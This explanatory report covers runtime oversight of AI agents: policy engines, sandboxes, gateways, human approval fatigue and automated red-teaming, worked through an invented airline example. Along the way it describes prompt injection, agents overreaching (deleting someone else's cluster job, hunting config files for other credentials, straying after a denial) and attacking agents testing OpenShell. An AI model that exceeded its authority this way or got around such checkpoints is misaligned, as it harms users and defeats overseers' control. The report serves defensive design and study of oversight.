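# Overseeing AI agents with runtime policy engines and automated red-teaming

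## Why agents need automated oversight

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The model produces only text, including tool calls, which are structured requests to do something such as send an email or run a command. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out these requests. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and run computer systems, and a busy agent takes far more actions than anyone can check. Two kinds of automated oversight have emerged in response. A policy engine is software outside the agent that compares each proposed action with written rules and allows it, denies it or asks a person. Automated red-teaming uses AI systems to generate, run and score attacks on an agent or its safeguards, so that the owner learns of weaknesses before outsiders do.

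### Agents, tool calls and trajectories

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a message to the user or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the text it has already sent, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

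A hypothetical airline's customer-service agents make one million tool calls a day. A passenger writes that she can no longer fly on Friday and wants a refund. The agent fetches her booking, reads the fare conditions, cancels the seat, refunds her card and emails a confirmation. Those five calls and their results make up the trajectory, the full sequence of what the agent did on the task. Two of the calls only read data, but the other three make changes that the airline may struggle to reverse, because another passenger may buy the seat within minutes and nobody can unsend an email.

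Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the trajectory, which is the record of what an agent said and did, from the outcome, which is the state of things once the agent has finished. A booking agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. An overseer who reads only the agent's closing message is therefore relying on weak evidence. The guide also describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 discovered a loophole in the booking policy. It failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's view, found the customer a better solution. An airline might object to an agent using a loophole in its policy, and most written policies have more than one.

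### Where harmful actions come from

An outsider can cause an agent to make a harmful call. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads to make it serve someone other than its user. Agents at the invented airline read email from strangers all day, so a message that looks like a complaint about lost luggage could trick an agent into sending a refund to a fraudster's account.

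Agents can also cause harm without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from its internal incident log for Claude Code, its coding agent. When a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. Another agent got a login error and started searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic distinguishes an honest mistake, where the agent misjudges how much its action will affect, from overreach, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. An agent could make either error when a passenger with two bookings writes "cancel my trip".

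Lastly, the model may pursue a goal that its user did not set. Before the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not seen this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for this behavior.

A check that sits between the agent and its tools can block a harmful call in the same way whatever caused it. A transfer of $4,000 to an unknown account is the same tool call whether it resulted from a fraudster's instructions, a misreading or the model's own aims, and the same refusal stops it. The cause matters more for detecting harmful calls. When an agent oversteps its authority without being attacked, its actions look like ordinary problem-solving, and there is no hostile text for a filter to find.

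### What happens when people approve each action

The obvious safeguard is to ask a person whether a proposed action should run. Claude Code did this by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began to hand the decision to a second language model, which this report calls a model judge and Anthropic calls a classifier. At the invented airline, reviewers who spent ten seconds on each call would need about 2,800 hours to check one day's million calls, or nearly 350 people working eight-hour shifts.

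Hiring human reviewers would not be enough, because their attention fades. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts switched off. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command.

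A 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself that users approve prompts without reading them. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, and an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual actions. This difference is more suggestive of inattention, though a plan also gives users more to disagree with. Testing whether users read the prompts requires showing them some that they should refuse.

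Anthropic tested whether people would block a dangerous command, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, testers blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed, and neither blocked the remaining 110. Commenting on the result, the software developer Simon Willison pointed to the 11% that the classifier would still have let through.

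Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it a week before that product became the default. The testers were also not working in their own code. A contractor in a throwaway environment has less reason to read a prompt than an engineer whose database is at stake, so 13.6% is probably too low for people who care about what they are working on. The decline over time is harder to explain away. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, although the stakes were equally low throughout. (Even here, the testers who got through fifty prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest.)

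Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those under the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to the two modes and a model did the grading.

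In an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who approved or denied every action themselves blocked 59.6% of this overreach, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts, each with a plain-language description of the data, recipient or amount of money involved. This probably explains much of the gap, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

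Even so, four in ten of the unrequested actions went through. For other participants, a model screened the actions first and referred the doubtful ones to them. It referred all seven cases of overreach, but people approved them 46% of the time. Another group wrote standing rules that set whether the assistant should go ahead, ask or never act for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and blocked less than any other group. Nine in ten of the unrequested actions that ran in this group ran because a person approved them when prompted.

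User review sometimes fails because the approval prompt gives too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A short, routine-looking command can run a script that the user has never opened.

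Developers who review their agents' code carefully do not seem to be much more careful when approving their agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, the figure was 61%. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how much each person used agents. Only 20% said they keep or audit a log of what their agents do. These are self-reports from a volunteer sample, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Developers who inspect the line-by-line record of changes were less likely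 to approve several of the riskiest types of action without close review, perhaps because the record gives them something specific to look at.

Software that learns from past approvals would also learn from any given out of fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, in which case a permission system should not treat it as a lasting preference.

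Human review still makes sense when decisions are few and the stakes are high. Anthropic recommends that users review changes to critical production systems by hand. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts on Anthropic's site, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who verifies each tool call whenever a session touches live infrastructure. It also describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who runs three or four sessions in parallel, too many for him to read every call, and checks in when he needs to.

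### The policy engine and the reference monitor

With a policy engine, people have fewer actions to review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the engine applies deny rules first, then allow rules, and sends any action that matches neither to a person. Deny rules always take priority. The designer sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do. The invented airline might deny every refund to an account other than the one that paid, allow all look-ups, and send refunds above $500 to a supervisor. The rules still have to decide nearly every case, because if 1% of a million daily calls went to people, they would face 10,000 decisions a day and become fatigued again.

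The idea is much older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed a problem at the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Many of them would write their own programs, and any of them might be hostile. Drawing on earlier work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning, Anderson proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a running program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may access. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test, exhaustively if necessary.

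These requirements apply to agents almost unchanged. If the airline's agents can reach the refund system without going through the engine, the engine can't enforce the refund rules. If an agent can edit the rule file, it can remove the rules that restrict it. An engineer can also read all of a compact rule checker and test it thoroughly, which nobody can do with the billions of numbers inside a language model.

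Anderson's monitor suits agents less well in one respect, because it checks whether the user has authority, and an agent normally acts with its user's authority already. The airline's agent is allowed to cancel bookings, but it does harm when it cancels the wrong one. Salerno and colleagues likewise ask permission systems to separate what an agent is allowed to do from what its user intended. A list of permitted tools cannot express that difference, so the rules for an agent must cover more than who is asking for what.

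Anderson also stated that the monitor only contains running programs. Someone has to define separately what makes the system secure, given its intended users and the expected threats, because a policy engine will enforce a badly chosen rule exactly as written.

### What red-teaming adds

A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find out where it fails. A policy engine enforces only the rules people have already written, and the red team looks for what those rules miss. Suppose the invented airline's engine caps every refund at $500. An automated red team attacks a test copy of the service overnight and finds a trajectory in which one booking received refunds totaling several times its fare, each under the cap. The engine applied its rule correctly, but the rule covered only single refunds, and nobody had written one for their total. The airline adds the missing rule, repeats the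 attack to confirm that it now fails, and replays a batch of ordinary trajectories to confirm that honest customers still get their refunds.

Anthropic went through such a cycle with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo shared attacks that had succeeded against the Claude Code classifier, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen.

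Much of an oversight system is ordinary software rather than AI. A policy engine usually compares a tool's name, an amount or an address with a rule, and gives the same verdict each time it sees the same input. Language models can draft rules from a company's written policy, judge actions that no rule settles, act as the attacker in red-teaming and propose fixes.

Some designs mix the two. Yan also built a prototype in which a language model sorts tools into categories such as spending or deleting, and plain code then applies the user's rule for each category. In a simulation that banned one category of action at a time, 14% of the tools that should have been stopped got through because the model had miscategorized them.

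## Deciding where to check an agent's actions

Before deciding where to put a policy engine, an operator needs to know everything the agent can reach, which is usually more than its listed tools. Ableidinger (2026) points out in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* that an agent running on a laptop typically inherits its user's access. That often includes the whole network, the file system and the credentials in memory.

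### Taking inventory

The inventory lists every tool, credential, data store and network route, with the worst thing that could happen through each. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), which describes a harness built at institutions of China's Ministry of Public Security, also counts the agent's long-term memory and audit logs as assets to protect. Text stored in memory can mislead the agent weeks later, and without trustworthy logs nobody can establish which call caused the damage.

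Part of the invented airline's inventory might look like this:

| What the agents can reach | Worst outcome |
|---|---|
| Refund tool | Money goes to a fraudster and the airline cannot recover it |
| Cancellation tool | A passenger loses a seat on a full flight |
| Email tool | One passenger's details go to another |
| Payment system's key | Anyone who copies it can issue refunds without the agent |
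| Booking database | Every passenger's record leaks or disappears |
| Shell on the reporting server | Depends on what else is on that machine |
| Open internet access | Any data the agent has read can leave the company |

The shell is the hardest item to assess. If the payment key sits in a file on the reporting server, an agent with a shell there can issue refunds even without the refund tool. Moving the key to another machine solves that problem without requiring a rule.

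Agents also tend to keep credentials after finishing the tasks that needed them. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which lists what its policy engine does not do, describes an agent that receives an email credential for one task and still holds it during the next, unrelated task. Anyone who takes control of the agent during the second task also gets the email access. The engine does not track these leftover credentials, so Microsoft suggests using credentials that expire quickly.

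Each agent on the inventory also needs an owner. Organizations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's monitoring service, between May and November 2026, and Microsoft (2026) lists ownership first among the questions this raises.

### Four places for a checkpoint

The operator can check actions inside the harness, at a gateway in front of the tools, in the operating system or at the edge of the network. Two actions at the invented airline show how these locations compare. In the first, an agent proposes to refund $400 to a card that wasn't used to buy the ticket. In the second, an agent on the reporting server runs a shell command that starts a script. The command looks routine, but the script deletes the booking archive and uploads a copy to an outside server.

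A checkpoint inside the harness runs after the model proposes an action and before the action is executed. It has the tool's name and arguments and, if the harness passes them along, the earlier steps of the trajectory. It can therefore compare the card in the refund call with the card in the booking the agent just fetched, and refuse the call if they differ. For the shell command, it has only a line of text that names a script, which doesn't show the script's effects. The same gap led users to approve file-damaging commands in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The checkpoint could read the script, but a script can start other programs, and reading code is not a reliable way to learn what it will do.

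The agent may also be able to tamper with this checkpoint. NVIDIA (2026), which supplies infrastructure for controlling agents, argues that an agent cannot govern itself and that its controls belong in the surrounding infrastructure. The argument is strong for an agent whose shell runs under the same account as the harness, because the agent may be able to use that shell to change the checkpoint. It is much weaker for the airline's refund agent, which cannot change the checkpoint if none of its tools can write to the harness's machine.

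A gateway is a separate service between the agents and the tools. It receives the refund's arguments and can also refuse the call, if it looks up the original payment itself. It receives the passenger's request only if the harness forwards the conversation. Its main advantage is that it can hold the payment key, so an agent that bypasses the gateway has no credential for the payment system. The same gateway can serve every agent in the company, whatever harness each uses. It can also monitor the tools. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a reference page on Microsoft's engine, describes a gateway that raises an alert when a tool's description changes between calls. This matters because the model reads those descriptions and an attacker can hide instructions in them. But the script on the reporting server runs locally, so the gateway can't check it.

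An operating-system sandbox confines the agent's process and every program it starts. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles each attempt to open a file or launch a program, so it can refuse to delete the archive no matter which program asks. The agent cannot loosen these restrictions from inside the sandbox unless the kernel or the configuration has a flaw. However, the kernel would still permit the deletion if the archive were in a folder that the agent may write to. It also cannot recognize and block a refund sent by a permitted program over an encrypted connection to a permitted address.

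A checkpoint at the network boundary handles only traffic that leaves the machine. It blocks the upload because the outside server is not on the approved list, but it misses the deletion, which produces no traffic, and allows the refund, which goes to an approved address. Some boundary checks can read the request as well as its destination. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* gives the example of a policy that lets an agent read from a service but not write to it. That policy would not help the airline, since blocking writes to the payment system would stop every refund. To block only the bad refund, the boundary check would need to interpret card numbers and amounts, which is the gateway's job. The agent cannot interfere with the boundary check as long as the machine has no other way out.

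So the airline needs to check the refund at the harness or the gateway, the deletion at the sandbox, and the upload at the network boundary. If it can start with only one of these, it should choose based on the inventory. An agent without a shell gains little from a sandbox, but an agent that writes and runs its own code can get around most rules about tool names.

### Two engines inside the harness

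Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source policy engine with several companion packages, on 2 April 2026. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the engine intercepts each action before it runs, using hooks that popular agent frameworks already provide. Each agent also gets a cryptographic identity, which lets other agents verify who sent a message, and a trust score from 0 to 1,000 that falls when the agent behaves oddly. The toolkit uses four privilege rings, an idea from processor design, to separate the governance software, the programs that coordinate agents, ordinary agents and outside code. A kill switch terminates an agent in an emergency.

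The toolkit implements these rings in application software, not hardware, and Microsoft recommends placing containers and network restrictions underneath it to catch attempts to escape. The product is also still changing quickly. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, covers releases up to version 4.1.0. It notes that the packages remain in public preview and cites no production deployments.

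The policy layer for version 5.0 of the Agent Governance Toolkit is the Agent Control Specification, in which a policy engine makes each decision and the harness has to enforce it. Microsoft defines eight moments at which the harness consults the engine: at start-up and shutdown, on the user's input and the final output, and before and after each model call and each tool call. Each time, the harness sends a snapshot of the situation, and the engine returns a verdict to allow, warn, deny or escalate to a person. The toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* adds a fifth verdict, which rewrites the content, for example to remove personal data.

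The engine stores nothing between these consultations, so if the airline writes a rule about the total refunded on a booking, the harness must include the earlier refunds in every snapshot. If it leaves them out, the engine applies the rule correctly to an incomplete total, and the verdict doesn't show that any refunds are missing.

Google Cloud intervenes only when the model proposes a tool call. In its example, a user and an agent can plan a marketing campaign freely, and the policy applies only when the agent tries to launch it. This approach is simpler and doesn't interfere with harmless conversation. Microsoft's additional checkpoints let an operator inspect a tool's result before the model reads it, which is when a prompt injection would enter.

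In Agentao, the harness by Jin and colleagues, much depends on the order of the rules because the first match decides the outcome. Each rule has conditions on the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the run, and an outcome of allow, ask or deny. The engine first applies fixed safety denials, then refuses any change if the agent is in read-only mode. Next it applies the deny rules for this run, then the rules of the host (the application that contains the agent), and finally the presets of the chosen permission mode. If nothing matches, the engine asks a person when the tool's settings require confirmation, and otherwise allows the call.

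A broad allow rule cannot override the run's own denials, because those are checked early. Among the host's rules, the first match wins, so a broad allow rule placed above a narrow deny rule cancels it. The deny-first arrangement from the previous section avoids this problem. Jin and colleagues write that ambiguous cases fail closed, and their engine does reject malformed calls and unknown tools. But at the last step, a known tool that matches no rule runs by default unless someone has marked it for confirmation. If the invented airline added a tool for issuing vouchers and its developer forgot the mark, agents could issue vouchers freely. Jin and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee of safety.

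### OpenShell and the layers around the agent

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, puts the controls outside the harness. Each agent runs in a sandbox. A separate program, the supervisor, checks outbound requests against the policy, and the agent has no other path to the network, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*. Another component manages sandboxes and policies. NVIDIA calls it the gateway, but it is not a gateway in the sense used above. OpenShell also includes a policy prover, which checks mathematically that a policy grants no more permissions than the organization allows.

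NVIDIA's sandbox uses two Linux kernel features, one to limit which files a process can open and another to limit which requests it can make to the kernel. The file and process limits are fixed when the sandbox starts, but operators can change the network rules while the agent works. Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents* reports that the limits also apply to code the agent generates and to any programs or sub-agents it starts. The script at the invented airline would therefore have the same file limits as the command that launched it.

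NVIDIA announced OpenShell in March 2026, and by 3 November it had reached version 0.1.7, according to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*. An optional companion, Sentry, runs on a separate processor. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes one of NVIDIA's server designs, in which this processor sits on the path between the agent and its model. This position is useful because the agent cannot take a new step without its model. But a script that is already running doesn't need the model, so the sandbox still has to contain it.

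### What the vendors' claims measure

Microsoft advertises a latency below 0.1 milliseconds for evaluating the rules, and says this is the whole overhead for a single agent in a single process. When agents on different machines exchange messages, it expects 5 to 50 milliseconds per exchange, mostly for cryptography and network travel. Even that delay would hardly matter to a passenger waiting for a refund. Speed also doesn't show that a rule is good, since the $500 cap from the previous section would have approved each of the repeated refunds in a fraction of a millisecond.

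A reported rate of 0.00% for policy violations that get through has a similar limit. It is useful evidence that the engine applies its rules correctly, but it excludes harmful actions that no rule forbids.

Microsoft also describes the toolkit as the first to address all ten risks in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, issued this list in December 2025. Microsoft matches each risk to a feature:

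| Risk | In plain terms | Matching feature |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | Someone redirects the agent to a different goal | A classifier that judges intent |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Limits on tools and a tool gateway |
| Identity abuse | An agent acts with an identity or privileges it should not have | Signed identities and trust scores |
| Supply chain | An outside component is malicious or compromised | Signed plugins |
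| Code execution | The agent runs dangerous code | Privilege rings with resource limits |
| Memory poisoning | False or hostile text enters the agent's memory | A majority vote among models |
| Insecure communications | Outsiders read or alter messages between agents | Encryption |
| Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to others | Automatic cut-offs |
| Exploitation of human trust | People approve what they should question | Approval by several people |
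| Rogue agents | An agent acts outside its authority | Isolation and the kill switch |

The table shows that Microsoft has built something for each risk, but not how often each feature works. Microsoft's own list of limitations partly addresses this. Prompt injection is a common route to goal hijacking, and the toolkit does not detect injected instructions that corrupt an agent's reasoning, though it may still block the resulting action. An agent could also misuse its tools by reading a customer list and posting it to a public channel, because the toolkit does not connect two actions that the policy allows separately. A kill switch is useful only once something has identified the agent as rogue. Rubinlake also cites an independent red-team analysis that found the architecture sound in theory but listed 15 ways to bypass the enforcement.

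NVIDIA has tested OpenShell against an adversary. In ten half-hour sessions and two two-hour sessions, attacking agents tried to gain write access to a protected code repository by proposing changes to the policy. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. Biometric Update reports that OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and that no attacker wrote to the repository. This is encouraging evidence for backing up a model's judgment with a fixed check, but the fixed check had to catch only one mistake. NVIDIA also ran the test itself, on one target and for only nine hours in total. If the twelve sessions were alike, attackers could have a success rate of about one session in five and still plausibly fail in all twelve.

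NVIDIA has also said that its platform could have prevented a breach in which OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted test and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody can check this claim without rerunning the incident with the platform configured as it would have been at the time.

### How a checkpoint should fail

A checkpoint will eventually crash, time out or receive a request it cannot interpret. It fails closed if it then blocks the action and fails open if it lets the action through. Microsoft's engine fails closed when an error occurs during evaluation. But if a developer installs it and forgets to load any rules, it allows every action, and Microsoft warns that the dashboard can still show the agent as governed. A strict mode prevents this by denying every action that no rule explicitly allows. Similarly, since version 0.1.6, OpenShell's gateways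 do not start until the operator has configured authentication.

Failing closed can also cause harm. The invented airline's agents make about 7,000 calls every ten minutes, so an outage would interrupt many tasks partway through. If an agent cancels a passenger's seat and the engine then blocks the refund, the passenger is worse off than if neither call had run. Microsoft's toolkit can try to undo the earlier steps when a later one fails, but *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* warns that this may leave outside systems half-changed. The airline could use its inventory to set the behavior for each tool, so that look-ups of flight times fail open and refunds fail closed. It could also check the refund before cancelling the seat.

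The agent also reacts to a denial. Agentao adds a message about the refusal to the model's context, and the agent continues from there. NVIDIA warns that agents can stray from their task when an action is blocked, and the agent in Anthropic's log similarly went looking for other credentials after a login error. If the message says only "denied", the agent has good reason to try another route. The airline's message could say that refunds to a different card need a supervisor and that the agent should hand the case over. This message would give the agent a legitimate next step without listing the exact conditions, which an agent under an attacker's influence could use to search for a gap. Several denials in one trajectory are a good reason to pause the agent.

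Some denials should reach a person. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* reports that OpenShell lets a blocked agent propose a change to its own policy, which a developer then approves or rejects, and that Salesforce has built this into its Slack messaging service. This keeps work moving, but approving a policy change is a bigger decision than approving a single action. A supervisor who approves one refund to a new card risks $400, but if she approves a rule that permits such refunds, the airline is exposed to repeated losses until someone notices. Because people readily approve prompts, the airline should reserve human review for irreversible actions that could do serious harm and for any request to widen permissions. If nobody answers in time, the action should not run.

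None of these choices will work if the agent can act with the engine's privileges. The engine should run under its own account, with rule files that the agent cannot write to and logs that it cannot alter. OpenShell also keeps credentials from the agent. It gives the agent a placeholder and substitutes the real key when a request goes to an approved address, so even an agent that leaks everything in its memory does not leak the key. The agent's identity should also be separate from the user's. IBM's agent identity system, which works with OpenShell, can record which agent performed an action and which person it acted for. An investigator can then distinguish a refund that an employee issued from one that an agent issued in her name.

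Every such arrangement still depends on some component being secure. Jin and colleagues assume that the host application and the operating system are sound, and Agentao offers no defense if an attacker controls the whole machine. Sentry addresses that case by running the monitor on a separate processor, but it requires NVIDIA's hardware, and HotHardware found few details of how its threat detection works.

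## Writing rules for single actions

A checkpoint needs rules, and most companies already have them in their staff manuals. Suppose the invented airline's manual reads: "Passengers may cancel a flexible ticket at any time before departure, and any other ticket within 24 hours of booking it." A new employee could follow that as written, but before a policy engine can apply it, someone has to decide which tool call it governs, which facts matter, where the engine gets those facts, and what verdict follows from them. The result is a stateless rule, which means its verdict depends only on the proposed action and current facts, not on what the agent did earlier.

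### From a sentence to a rule

The action here is a call to the cancellation tool, which takes a booking number. The rule's author should also check the inventory for other tools with the same effect. If a general tool for editing bookings can set the status to "cancelled", an agent could cancel through it and the rule would never run.

The manual mentions the fare, the departure and the time of booking. It leaves out whether the person asking owns the booking, because human staff check that without a reminder. It also leaves unclear whether a passenger who has flown out but not yet back can cancel. The airline has to decide that before anyone can write the rule. Suppose it decides that nobody can cancel a booking once any flight in it has departed.

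Each fact needs a source that neither the agent nor the passenger can alter:

| Fact | Trustworthy source | Poor source |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | The login session | A name in the passenger's message |
| Owner, fare and time of booking | The booking database | The agent's summary of the booking |
| Whether a flight has departed | The flight-operations system | The timetable, which ignores delays |
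| The current time | The engine's own clock | A time in the tool call |

If the fare type is added to the cancellation tool's inputs so that the rule can read it there, the rule depends on the agent to fill it in accurately. If the agent has misread the booking, or a passenger has misled it, the rule will correctly apply the policy for the wrong fare type.

In readable pseudocode, the rule looks like this:

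```
when the agent calls cancel_booking(number):

    booking  = look up number in the booking database
    customer = the account in the login session
    now      = the engine's clock

    if there is no such booking              -> deny
    if booking.owner is not customer         -> deny
    if any flight in booking has departed    -> deny
    if booking.fare is "flexible"            -> allow
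    if now - booking.made_at <= 24 hours     -> allow
    otherwise                                -> deny
```

A passenger who bought a basic ticket at 6 p.m. on Monday asks to cancel it at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The booking is hers, she flies on Friday, and the fare is not flexible, so the engine checks how long ago she bought the ticket. Fifteen hours have passed, so it allows the call.

Another passenger bought a basic ticket nine days ago but writes that he bought it this morning. The agent accepts his claim and proposes the same call. The engine reads the booking time from the database, finds no line that allows the cancellation, and denies it. His message can't change the result, however persuasive it is, because the rule doesn't use it as an input.

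### Cedar and Rego

A company could put this logic in the program that runs the cancellation tool, but an auditor would then have to read the program to find out who may cancel what. Policy languages keep the rules in separate files. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, developed one called Cedar and released it as open source. As Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar*, each policy either permits or forbids something. It can name who is acting, the action and the thing acted on, and it can add conditions. To decide a request, Cedar finds every policy that matches and applies one test:

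*Allow the request if at least one permit matches and no forbid matches. Otherwise deny it.*

The airline's rule becomes one permit policy for flexible fares, another for tickets less than a day old, and forbid policies for departed flights and other people's bookings. Actions are denied by default because each needs at least one permit policy that allows it, so agents could not use the forgotten voucher tool from the previous section until someone wrote one for it. Unlike in Agentao, the order of the policies does not matter.

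A forbid overrides any permit, so exceptions to it must be written into the forbid itself. If the airline wants to let passengers cancel after a plane has turned back to the gate, for example, it must add that exception to the forbid. Default deny protects the airline only while its permits are narrow. An operator who permits every tool and then adds forbids still allows any action nobody thought to forbid.

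According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error and decides the request with the rest. When a permit fails this way, Cedar usually denies the request, which is safe. But if the forbid for departed flights checks a departure status and a booking has none, Cedar ignores the forbid, the permit for flexible fares still matches, and the cancellation goes through. Cedar's validator can catch this type of mistake in advance by comparing the policies with a description of the data, though its guarantee assumes that the live data fits that description.

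Open Policy Agent is an open-source engine for many kinds of software, and its policies are written in a language called Rego. Cedar returns only allow or deny, but a Rego policy can compute other values from the facts it receives, such as "send to a supervisor" with a reason. However, Rego leaves more of the safety to the policy's author. If no rule gives "allow" a value, the result is undefined, and the calling program has to treat that as a refusal. Authors normally prevent undefined results by setting "allow" to false by default. If a policy has several "allow" rules, one match is enough. A denial overrides them only if the author makes "allow" require that no denial applies. If two rules assign different values to the same result, Open Policy Agent reports an error.

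Vendors already sell Rego-based controls for agents. Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents* describes a product that uses Rego to limit whom an agent can email and how much it can refund. The application receives the decision before the action runs and can stop, ask a person or explain the refusal to the agent.

Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, found Cedar 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three example applications. Speed is a weak reason to choose Cedar, though, when the agent's model takes far longer to propose an action than either engine takes to check it. A stronger reason is that software can prove things about Cedar's rules.

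### What formal analysis can prove

Cedar's designers left out general loops and other features that would make policies hard to reason about. As a result, software can translate a set of policies into a logical formula and pass it to a solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. The translation is exact, and the solver can always in principle reach an answer. Cutler and colleagues write that no earlier authorization language had such a translation.

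In one example, a to-do list application does not let interns create lists, and someone rewrites its policies to make them tidier. The solver searches for a request that the old and new versions would decide differently. It finds that interns can no longer see the lists they own, because the rewrite blocks two actions instead of one. Adding a condition fixes the mistake. Translating and solving such a check took 75 milliseconds on average, so a company could run one after every edit.

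AWS has released a toolkit for answering similar questions, such as whether a change grants any new permission or whether a new policy accidentally denies everything. The invented airline might ask whether its rules allow any request to cancel a booking with a departed flight. Testers could try thousands of bookings and still miss one that the rules wrongly allow to be cancelled, but a proof covers every booking the formula can represent.

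Cutler and colleagues also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove some properties of Cedar itself. They proved that default deny and the priority of forbids hold for every possible set of policies. These proofs apply to a mathematical model of Cedar, so the developers compare the model with the real program on large numbers of random inputs. This is good evidence that the two match, but not a proof.

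A proof about the rules doesn't show that the booking database is accurate, that 24 hours is the right limit, or that agents have no other way to cancel. Shawn Bice of AWS says in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* that a proof covers only the policies and the system that the organization has specified and modelled.

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy

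AWS uses Cedar in AgentCore Policy, which checks agents' tool calls at a gateway outside the agent's code. The service became generally available in thirteen AWS regions on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Unlike Microsoft's toolkit, AgentCore Policy denies every tool call when its engine has no policies.

Developers can write a rule in Cedar or describe it in English. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that when they use English, the service drafts the Cedar version, checks it against the list of tools, and warns if it is too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. One AWS example is a sentence that lets one named agent process refunds of less than $500. The resulting permit checks the caller's username and the amount in the tool call. If the invented airline adopted it, the engine would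 refuse a refund of exactly $500, which the airline may not have intended. It would also allow a refund of $499 on a $90 ticket, because the rule has no access to the fare.

Cedar can use any facts about a booking that an application supplies, but AgentCore builds its list of available facts from the tools' definitions. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, ordinary rules can use only the caller's identity and the values in the tool call, and operators cannot define new types of data such as a booking. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* lists the current time as well. The airline's cancellation rule depends on the fare and the time of booking, which are in its database, so the airline could not write it as an ordinary rule and would need custom code. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), which reprints an AWS article,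 describes small programs called interceptors that run before or after a tool call. An interceptor could look up the booking and refuse the cancellation, but the Cedar solver would not analyse its code.

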